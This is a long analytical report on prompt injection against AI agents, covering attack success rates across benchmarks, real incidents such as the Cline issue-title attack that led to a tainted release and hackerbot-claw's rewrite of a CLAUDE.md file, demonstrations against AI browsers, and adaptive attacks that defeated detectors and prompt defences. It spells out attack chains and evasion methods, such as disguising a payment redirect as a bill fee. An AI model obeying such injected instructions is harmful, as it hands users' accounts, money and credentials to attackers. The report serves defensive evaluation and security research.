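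Test results depend on the kind of agent as well as the model. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, in which results differed about tenfold across four kinds of use. In coding, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03 percent of single attempts against the model with its reasoning mode on. Anthropic's safeguards reduced that to 2.09 percent.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful injections against Opus 5 in a browser across 129 scenarios. Testers thought of those scenarios, so they may not represent what the agent will meet. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 percent, because at that rate there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios.

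Both companies have since released newer models, and robustness can fall from one version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's later card, thezvi notes that OpenAI found the two models less resistant to jailbreaks and had to adjust how they respond to high-risk requests. Jailbreak results don't carry over directly to prompt injection, but they are a reason to test each new version.

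### Tests with live accounts

In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues ran the agent OpenClaw with live test accounts. This avoids a problem with simulations, which can record that an agent tried to send an email even though the attempt might have failed in a real mailbox without a valid contact or permission. A language model judged each run. Where the attack should have had a concrete effect, the researchers also checked sent mail, transaction records or security settings for it.

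Across LivePI's 169 cases, the total success rate of prompt injections ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 percent among five models released before the current generation. Email, local documents and public web notes account for 50 cases each, made by combining ten ways of wording an injection with five malicious goals. Another 15 cases are group chat messages, and the last 4 use links to code repositories.

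Those totals correspond to 18 and 50 successful attacks. Both include the 15 group-chat attacks, which worked on every model because of OpenClaw's labelling. In the remaining 154 cases, attacks succeeded 3 times (1.9 percent) against the most resistant model and 35 times (23 percent) against the least resistant. A single flaw in the software around the model therefore caused 15 of the most resistant model's 18 failures. If Zhao and colleagues had included 50 group-chat cases instead of 15, every total would have been much higher for the same models.

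### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates the problem, because Gray Swan alone has produced six quite different rates for it.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5 |
| Public competition | Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1 |
| Rerun of successful attacks | Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 | 2.5 |
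| Benchmark reported by The Decoder | Success with one attempt | 4.7 |
| Benchmark reported by The Decoder | Success within 10 attempts | 33.6 |
| Benchmark reported by The Decoder | Success within 100 attempts | 63.0 |

The model looks better if only the first row is quoted than if only the last row is. Converting one row's figure into the other's would require the success rate in each scenario, and the formula for independent attempts can't replace those rates.

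Even two success rates that count the same thing can come from different kinds of attackers. A competition includes beginners, a fixed set of past attacks contains only texts that worked on some model, and an automated attacker like GPT-Red adapts to the model it is attacking. The rate also depends on which past attacks are chosen. Most of the attacks in the rerun had worked on weak models, and such attacks seldom work on strong ones, so a set with more attacks that had worked on strong models would have raised the rate for Opus 4.5 above 2.5 percent.

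The tests also differ in what the attacker wants the agent to do and in what counts as success. AgentDojo's standard injected tasks are unrelated to the user's request, while the competition asked for actions close to it. In Gong and colleagues' tests, models accepted actions related to the request more readily. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful even if the agent openly reports the action, but most of the competition's scenarios do not. A fair ranking would need the same cases, attackers, number of attempts and safeguards for every model, and it would hold only for that test.

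The office assistant's owner could not use any of these rates to estimate the chance of losing a contract. A tester who didn't know the company's rules would miss the route through the supplier record, see the software block every demand for the contract, and report a success rate of zero.

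## What have attacks on deployed agents relied on?

The six cases below, three real attacks and three demonstrations by researchers, show what attackers had learned about deployed agents before attacking them. No attacker in these cases is known to have needed instructions that the agent's owner kept private. Only one of the real attacks reached users.

### Cline: from an issue title to a software release

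Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editor or run from the command line. Its code is on GitHub, where anyone can file an issue, which is a public bug report or request. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan, described in *Clinejection* how a stranger could use that agent to take over Cline's releases:

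1. The attacker files an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper program. The software pastes the title straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent has permission to run shell commands, so it installs the program, which runs the attacker's code.
3. That code can't change Cline's source, because the agent's GitHub credentials don't allow it. But it can replace files in a cache that Cline's other automated jobs share.
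4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly version loads the altered files. This job holds the publishing credentials, and the attacker's code steals them.

As with the office assistant, the damage came from combining permissions. The maintainers had limited the agent's access to the repository but overlooked the shared cache.

Khan tried the injection on a copy of the repository, and the agent obeyed every time. He reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, got no answer, and published it on February 9. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes of publication but then revoked the wrong token. On February 17, someone used the token that still worked to publish a new version of the command-line program, which also installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines.

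That version stayed up for about eight hours, and Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* puts the downloads at roughly 4,000. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Rizwan found no theft of user data. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026) in February, also rated the impact as low. Users avoided worse harm because the attacker held back, since the same token could have been used to deliver malicious code.

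Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the attack to an issue filed on January 28, twelve days before Khan published. The issue is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from an archive. Its title copied the tests in Khan's practice repository, which Khan had left public. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter, because the same account had just probed a repository that another company had set up for such tests. He couldn't recover the script that the injection ran, so the link between this issue and the stolen token is an inference. The timing supports it, since Khan saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs from January 31.

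A public file in the repository contained the agent's prompt, its list of tools and the setting that let any GitHub user start it, so the attacker didn't have to extract anything from the agent. An attacker could also practise on a copy, as Khan did.

Cline has since made or promised changes that don't depend on hiding a prompt. It has removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived publishing tokens. It says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell.

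### hackerbot-claw: two agents that refused

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking open-source projects. It described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a security advisory dated March 1, warned that the campaign was scanning public repositories and stealing credentials.

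Most of the campaign involved no prompt injection. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis for StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, covers seven targets. Six had ordinary flaws in their automation, such as running code that a stranger had submitted or pasting a file name into a shell command. The worst damage was at Trivy, a widely used security scanner, where the attacker exploited such a flaw to steal a token, then used it to make the repository private and delete years of releases.

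The seventh target was an agent that reviews proposed changes to the ambient-code/platform project. The project keeps standing instructions for Claude in a file named CLAUDE.md. The attacker submitted a change that replaced 109 lines of this file, and the review software loaded the attacker's version as the project's own instructions. The new text told the agent to alter another file, commit the change and post a comment approving the submission. A later attempt disguised similar orders as review guidelines. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and warned the maintainers, and nobody merged the change.

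The project also had an allowlist that limited the agent to four commands for viewing and commenting, which Sharma credits as a further layer of protection. It would have stopped the agent from altering files, but the false approval was a comment, which the list allowed. If a maintainer had trusted that comment and merged the change, every later Claude session in the project would have loaded the attacker's instructions. The project later disabled the review workflow.

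The other agent belonged to Datadog, a monitoring company, and sorted incoming issues. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that hackerbot-claw filed two issues with injected text on February 27. In one, it told the agent to label every open issue, and in the other, to edit the file that lists who must approve changes. The agent refused both. Hamsen and colleagues found that even if the agent had obeyed, the attacker could not have reached sensitive secrets or inserted code.

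This attacker knew part of the system prompt. The injected text named several of the agent's rules and told it to ignore them. Hamsen and colleagues don't explain how the attacker learned the rules, but the prompt may have been in a file in the public repository, as Cline's was.

The attacker, hackerbot-claw, made poor use of this knowledge. It listed the agent's rules and demanded that the agent drop them, which is among the most familiar forms of injection. The contract thief in the office assistant example instead met the conditions of the company's rules. Two refusals are also weak evidence of safety. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts 21.7 percent of the time, and a model like that would nearly always refuse the first two attempts.

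Datadog's fix that day concerned another repository, where a command hidden in a file name had run.

### Demonstrations on products

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI systems within about ten days. The attacks worked in quite different ways, though Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents them as signs of a shared weakness. According to *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a summary in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, one team showed that an email could plant false instructions in an agent's long-term memory, which is an indirect prompt injection with a delayed effect. Another team made a model write insecure code by adding fewer than ten malicious examples to its training, so the attack happened before any agent read a stranger's text. A third, at the security company PromptArmor, found that the connectors between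 agents and outside services often gain new functions after the user has approved them.

The remaining demonstration targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, without showing the model any text from an attacker. The extension has nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, which start when the user clicks on a page at claude.ai. Researchers at Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a person had made the click. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that a second extension could therefore fake the click if the user had installed it and it could run scripts on claude.ai.

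By default, Claude for Chrome asks for approval before it acts, so the user could still refuse. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without approval, and TechRadar reports that the flaw's severity score rose from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10. Anthropic had already dealt with part of the problem in May, when it limited outside callers to the fixed tasks after a related flaw let them send any prompt. The forged click still worked in version 1.0.80 on July 7. According to OffSeq, Anthropic acknowledged the report and was tracking it as part of a broader issue.

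Bargury's company, Zenity, demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and extensions in August. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes one against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The newsletter's page contained hidden instructions to open WhatsApp, where the user was already logged in, and message every contact. Atlas followed them and invited each contact to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could spread.

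The researchers exploited a gap in Atlas's filters, which looked for threats written in English. They also mixed their instructions with the user's real request and claimed that the WhatsApp contacts were fake accounts in a test environment. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. Atlas then asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete it, and Rufus did. Rufus acted as a confused deputy, and the purchase required no injected text.

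Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas's protections earlier this year. By the time of the presentation, OpenAI had announced that it was retiring the browser. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Google was the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw Zenity found. Perplexity fixed the most serious one in its Comet browser. That flaw let an attacker use a calendar invitation to take over the user's computer, because the agent had permission to write local files.

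AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, when a developer asks them to assess the security of someone else's code. The researchers spread injected text through the code under review and got the agents to run a program of the attacker's choosing. The attack worked with the products' default settings, in modes that let the agent proceed without asking a person about each step. The attacker therefore needed to know only those settings and the task, and anyone who publishes a code library can expect some users to have it checked.

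### What the attackers had to know

| Case | What the attacker used | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's issue agent | Its prompt, tools and trigger | A public file, and a researcher's public tests |
| ambient-code's review agent | The name and role of its instruction file | The public repository |
| Datadog's issue agent | Some rules in its system prompt | Unknown, but probably the public repository |
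| Claude for Chrome | Nine built-in tasks and a missing check | The extension's code, which every user receives |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A gap in its filters | Trying out the product |
| Claude Code and Codex | Default settings and a common task | Documentation, or trying out the products |

In five of the six cases, attackers needed only public files, the product itself or ordinary guesswork. In the Datadog case, the attacker may have obtained private instructions, but the attack failed. The agent's instructions helped the attacker in the Cline case, but they were public. Without the prompt and the tool list, the attacker would have had to guess that an agent for sorting bug reports could run shell commands.

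Six cases can't show how often private instructions matter, because attacks on private agents are less likely to become known. Researchers tend to study products they can install. Open-source projects leave public records, which let Bargury reconstruct a deleted issue. If someone stole a contract through the office assistant, the evidence would be in the company's own logs, and the company might never notice the theft or choose not to disclose it.

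### Injected text on ordinary web pages

Two companies searched the web for injected text and published their results in the same week of April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month but leaves out most social media. Its researchers looked for well-known phrases from prompt injections. Most pages that contain such phrases are articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

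Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants or asked the assistants to add context to summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or stay off their site, and one tried to trap them on a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several that told an agent to delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought these looked like experiments or pranks by individuals and saw little sign of the methods researchers had published.

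The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so it is hard to tell how much this means. Suppose the November scan found n malicious pages and the February scan 1.32n, and each count varies as independent random events would. The increase is 0.32n, with a standard error of about √(2.32n). It is larger than chance would usually produce only if

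0.32n > 1.96 √(2.32n), or n > 87.

The rise could be noise, because there were fewer than about 87 malicious pages in November. Monthly changes in the archive's size could also explain part of it.

Forcepoint, a security company, searched live sites for similar phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples. Two were meant to make an agent send money, in one case a fixed sum of $5,000. One was meant to obtain an API key, one to delete files, and one to send the agent to a site's administration page. The other five were meant to steer or suppress what an AI would write about the page. Most were hidden from human readers, for instance in code comments or in type one pixel high.

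These examples are thin evidence for Sewani's claims that criminals are actively using prompt injection and that wording repeated on several sites comes from organised tooling. He names no victim, and the wording may also recur because people copy jokes from one another. The text with the API key request also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

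Neither scan would easily have found an informed attacker. Both started by searching for stock phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, which an attacker who knows the agent doesn't need. A false notice of a supplier's new address, for example, would contain no such phrase, and it would arrive by email, which neither company searched. The scans therefore mainly cover people who write for any AI that happens to visit their pages.

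Some attackers had a more specific target. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March what it called the first observed use of injected text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, according to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The attacker knew at least that an AI would review the advertisement and what decision it had to make.

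### Criminal tools

Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The April scans are therefore not a reliable guide to current attacks, although people can build and sell such tools long before anyone uses them successfully.

A good tool would save attackers from having to learn about each agent themselves. The person who attacked Cline already saved effort by copying Khan's test text. hackerbot-claw's public profile described an index of 47 weakness patterns, which it used to scan repositories automatically. Hamsen and colleagues count more than 10,000 public workflows that use the same Claude component as Datadog's issue agent. A program can read all of those workflow files and pick out the agents that accept text from strangers and can also run commands,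 so when an agent's configuration is public, an attacker can learn its permissions with almost no effort.

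## Which added prompts, filters and checks still work when the attacker knows them?

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can add defences such as a warning in the prompt or a filter on incoming text. Attackers can often learn how these defences work, because many come from published papers or free software. Most have failed in tests where the attacker could try many times and see how the defended agent responded. AttriGuard, which reruns each of the agent's decisions, did better, but its own developers ran the attacks against it. Several filters do stop cruder attacks, though some also remove text the agent needs for its work.

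### How the defences work

Spotlighting alters untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposes three methods. Delimiting puts markers around the text, marking inserts a special symbol throughout it, and encoding rewrites it in a code the model can read. The system prompt tells the model to treat anything in this form as data.

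Shi and colleagues tested marking on Gemini by inserting a marker at every eighth character of an email's sender, subject and body. They found that it worked mainly by breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them. They expected this effect to be weaker in some languages. Results reported for "Spotlighting" can also come from different defences, since Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks the trusted text instead.

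With prompt sandwiching, when the office assistant opens an email to find a delivery schedule, the software repeats the employee's request below the email so that the model reads the request last.

A detector screens text before the agent reads it. PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on examples of injections and ordinary text. Each gives the text a score, and the software blocks or deletes anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary text. Google sells a detector, Model Armor, but has not published its design. DataFilter is a larger model that is meant to remove any injected instructions and return the rest of the text.

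DataSentinel relies on a hidden value. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, use a separate detector model to check each input:

1. The software tells the detector to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows.
2. It adds the email after this instruction.
3. If the detector repeats the key, the software lets the email through. If the detector does something else, the software assumes that the email contains an injection and blocks it.

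Liu and colleagues trained the detector against attacks that adapt to it. Write θ for the detector's weights, x for the attacker's text and L for a loss that is large when the attack gets past the detector. The training looks for

min over θ of max over x of L(θ, x).

DataSentinel alternates between finding stronger attacks and adjusting the detector to catch them. Liu and colleagues reported that it detected both existing and adaptive attacks.

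### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel and 11 other defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for the attacker. They released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues' study is also in the programme of the 2026 USENIX Security conference. All their attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
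2. Score each one by how close it brings the defended system to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method or the pool of candidates, and propose again.

They ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, but they found gradients unreliable for language models and tried them against only one defence. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which also received the method section of the paper describing each defence. The third was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight texts at a time and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case. In the fourth, people in a public competition carried out the attacks.

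These attacks need different kinds of access to the target. Gradient-based attacks require the model's weights. The reinforcement learning attack scored its texts partly by the model's output probabilities. People in the competition needed only to read what the agent wrote and did. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have stopped few of the attacks below.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
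|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompt | Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Trained model | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Trained model | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Trained model | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 90% or more |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 90% or more |
| Detector | Model Armor | 90% or more |
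| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden value | DataSentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden value | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

These rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark its developers had used. For DataSentinel, the target model had one task, such as judging whether a message was positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make it classify messages as spam or normal instead. To avoid detection, the attack also had to leave the detector repeating its key. It succeeded with text that presented the new task as a clarification of the old one, treated the message's mood as evidence of whether it was spam, and contained no instruction to stop repeating the key.

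The attacker didn't have to guess the key, since the detector produced it. But during training, the attack's score depended on the probability that the detector would repeat the key, and a stranger sending an email could not normally see this probability.

### What the defence adds to the model

For Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the gap between 1 percent success with static attacks and above 95 percent with the search may be partly due to the model's own resistance to static attacks. The 1 percent came from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, which let through only 5 percent of static attacks with no added defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of static attacks only from 30 to 28 percent.

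Comparing each defence with the same model undefended is fairer. The table shows the percentage of 80 AgentDojo cases in which each attack succeeded and the percentage of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent finished.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks finished | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | GPT-5 Mini: tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
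| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 | 0 | 69 | 75 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 | 0 | 75 | 77 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 | 0 | 81 | 42 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 | 0 | 56 | 61 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 | 0 | 49 | 54 |

Static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so any defence added to it would have scored perfectly in a static test, even one that did nothing. Under the search, Spotlighting lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. With 80 cases on each side, the standard error of that 28-point drop is

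√(0.75 × 0.25 / 80 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 80) ≈ 0.074,

so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt defences add no robustness, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but not this result. They expect that a larger budget would also defeat the defences on GPT-5 Mini, though they did not test that.

PIGuard made the largest difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent finished only 39 percent of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74 percent. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks. Text that reads like ordinary business mail can pass every detector for the same reason, so adding detectors can help less than it would if their misses were independent. In that case, two detectors that each missed 10 percent of attacks would together miss only 1 percent.

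In the office assistant example, an honest supplier that has moved and a thief posing as one could send the same email, with the same invoice number and only a different new address. A detector that checks only the email will flag both equally often. To stop 90 percent of such thefts, it would have to block 90 percent of honest notices. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the email, such as a phone call to the supplier's old number.

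### The human competition

Over 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for attacks on 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, then revise their attacks. But the organisers gave the models false names and did not tell participants which defences might be in place.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. But this compares the search with all the participants combined. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

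The competition results show little sign that the defences slowed participants down. For each of four defences (Spotlighting, sandwiching, PromptGuard and Protect AI), the organisers ran the same task with and without the defence on six model settings. In 16 of the 24 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence in place. The defences probably did not help the attackers. Participants may have reused texts that had already worked on the same task, and each defence was tested on only one task, so the rates are weak evidence of its average effect.

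### Earlier defences that failed the same way

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, half a year before Nasr and colleagues' work. Three were detectors, including one that flags improbable text. Four changed the agent's input, by warning the model, putting delimiters around tool results, repeating the request or paraphrasing the text. The last was a model trained on examples of attacks.

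The attacker had the weights of both the agent's model and the detector, and used them to compute a string to add to the injection. Against detectors, the string had to serve two purposes at once, so the search minimised

L_joint = α L_attack + (1 − α) L_detect.

L_attack is small when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect is small when the detector is likely to pass the text, and α sets the balance between them. A trained detector caught 61 percent of the original injections but only 1 percent of the optimised ones on one agent and 10 percent on the other.

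Zhan and colleagues' attacks succeeded in more than half of 100 cases against each defence. This shows that the defences can fail, but not how much protection each provided, because the undefended baseline used only the original injections and not the optimised strings. On the agent built on Llama 3 8B, the original injections succeeded in only 9 percent of cases with no defence, so the optimised strings had to overcome the model's own resistance as well as the defence. Both models were also small. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites later work which found that such attacks are less effective on larger and newer models.

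Researchers had learned the same lesson from image classifiers. A slight change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many defences against such changes looked strong until someone adapted the attack to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study that broke 13 defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. An adaptive test can therefore miss a flaw that a better attack would exploit.

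Nasr and colleagues note that simple algorithms are better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, but skilled people often outperform algorithms at finding attacks on language models. A person might therefore break a text defence that an automated search could not.

### The case for imperfect filters

Tests that give attackers almost unlimited budgets arguably exaggerate the danger to an ordinary business, because few people who attack a company's agent will run 800 queries against a copy of its defence. A filter can stop attackers who send a stock phrase and move on, and Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. A filter can also make a determined attacker work harder, and each blocked message can alert the company.

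AutoDojo is a good test of this argument because its attacker does not know which defence is installed, or whether there is one. Ma and colleagues had the attacker put an injection in a document that the agent would read, such as a bill, and used a language model to improve the injection over six rounds. In each round, the model reviewed earlier injections, guessed why some had failed and wrote one new version. Its only feedback was how many times each version had worked, which an attacker who redirects payments could find out by checking the receiving bank account.

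The same text also had to work for every user request that led the agent to that document, because the attacker could not know what a user would ask. Six rounds therefore took more than six runs of the agent. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, in percent, over 389 attack cases and 57 ordinary tasks.

| Added defence | Static attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
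| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Reminder to ignore instructions | 39.3 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 51.7 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| Protect AI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |

These results support part of the argument. PIGuard stopped every stock injection and roughly halved the adaptive attacker's success rate. DataFilter was less effective, but with it the agent completed only one fewer of the 57 tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attacker succeeded 4.6 percent of the time against PIGuard, far below the 71 percent that Nasr and colleagues reached with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks differ, but differences between the attackers probably explain much of the gap. Nasr and colleagues' search had more queries, worked on one case at a time and received the detector's scores.

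A blind attacker, who learned nothing about the filter, still got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases on GPT-4o-mini. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The static injection ordered the agent to send money, and PIGuard deleted the order. The adaptive version contained no order. It added a small fee and a new account number to the bill, so PIGuard did not delete it and the agent paid the attacker. This resembles the false change of address in the office assistant example.

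PIGuard protected the agent least when the user let a document decide what the agent should do. Attacks succeeded in 17.3 percent of cases when the request stated the action and all its details, but in 54.2 percent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked, such as the items on a list. The second rate comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with the other filters. An employee who tells the office assistant to deal with the morning's mail is making the riskier kind of request.

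Telling the attacker about the PIGuard filter's scores and its reasons for blocking texts lowered the attack success rate from 28.0 to 23.4 percent. Ma and colleagues found that the attacking model then wrote texts that were good at passing the filter but worse at steering the agent. A more skilful attacker would have ignored the extra information, as in other tests where such information seemed to hurt the attacker.

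The value of stopping careless attackers also depends on how well the model resists injection on its own. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the stock injection worked 0.3 percent of the time and AutoDojo's worked 1.8 percent. PIGuard reduced AutoDojo's successes from 7 to 3 in 389 cases, but the agent finished 27 ordinary tasks instead of 40. That trade makes sense only if a company expects even a few successful attacks to do serious harm.

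Losses were worse on AgentDyn's tasks. The GPT-4o-mini agent finished 1 of 60 tasks with Protect AI's detector, compared with 28 without it. Ma and colleagues had the software delete every sentence the detector flagged, so some of the loss may come from the deletions rather than from the detector's accuracy. A company could have a person review flagged messages instead, but this would take staff time.

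### Extra cost and alerts

Nasr and colleagues' results show roughly how much extra effort an attacker needs to get past filters. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Suppose the company has a 5 percent chance of noticing each failed attempt. An attacker who fails 12 times before succeeding goes unnoticed 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²), while one who fails 45 times goes unnoticed only 10 percent of the time (0.95⁴⁵). PIGuard would then provide real protection even though it can't stop a patient attacker.

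As with secret rules, this benefit disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere, and anyone can download Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard. A filter makes an attacker work harder only if he can't run it himself or the company changes it often enough that his practice goes out of date.

Alerts are useful only if someone can act on them. Let π be the share of incoming messages that are attacks, t the share of attacks that the filter flags, and f the share of honest messages that it flags. The share of alerts that are real attacks is

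πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 1 email in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter flags 90 percent of attacks and 1 percent of legitimate email. Fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real. An employee who has dismissed a hundred false alerts may well dismiss the next one. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would make nearly half the alerts real, if the filter still caught 90 percent of attacks.

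### Newer defences and informed attackers

Developers of newer defences increasingly test them against adaptive attacks, though the attackers vary widely. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that checks documents used to answer questions and removes passages it identifies as injected. The attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings, and placed a passage on the document's topic at each end of the document to get two chances of passing the filter. The attack succeeded in 4.8 percent of cases on one dataset and 23.2 percent on another. It followed a single design, so a search over many designs might do better.

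*The Model Knows Better* (2026) presents a defence for groups of medical AI agents in which a model judges a suspicious text against the observations in the case. Attacks written with knowledge of this check, including one that claimed someone had already done the checking, succeeded in 3 to 14 percent of cases, compared with 19 to 52 percent without the defence. Another attacker knew nothing about the defence but could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the system's answer. This attacker succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases, compared with 54 to 84 percent without the defence. The check reduced both kinds of attack, but in these tests a few retries helped the attacker more than knowing the defence did. An attacker with both advantages might do better still.

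The results for web agents are much worse. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who knew a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules and had up to ten rounds to revise a pop-up on a web page. The pop-up might say the user's session had expired and offer a sign-in button. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake sign-in page, before the defence raised an alarm. The average success rate was about 92 percent, both across 10 defence setups for agents that see only screenshots and across 11 for agents that also read the page's code.

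Part of the reason is that the button's destination appeared only in the page's code. A detector that inspects a screenshot can't tell a real sign-in button from a fake that looks identical, just as a text filter can't tell an honest notice of a new address from a false one. The averages may also hide a defence that did well. The agent couldn't see the destination either, so the averages don't show how the same defences would do against more obvious attacks.

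Filters built into commercial products are harder to assess because outsiders can rarely test the product without them. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's public service with all its external defences switched on. With at most 25 queries per case, they succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases, while an attack from a public toolkit succeeded in 2. They did not report the same test with the defences off, so it is unknown how much the filters contributed to these low success rates.

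### What a fair test must disclose

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker and of the work the defended agent could still do. Reports should include five things with it.

| Item | What testers should report |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker knew the defence's design, prompts and thresholds, the agent's rules and the user's task |
| Budget | Queries per case, the attacks tried, the model or people behind them, and success at several budgets |
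| Feedback | Whether the attacker saw only successes, or also the agent's answers, its reasoning or the filter's scores |
| False alarms | The share of honest text that the defence flags, and how often it asks a person to decide |
| Lost utility | Ordinary tasks finished with and without the defence |

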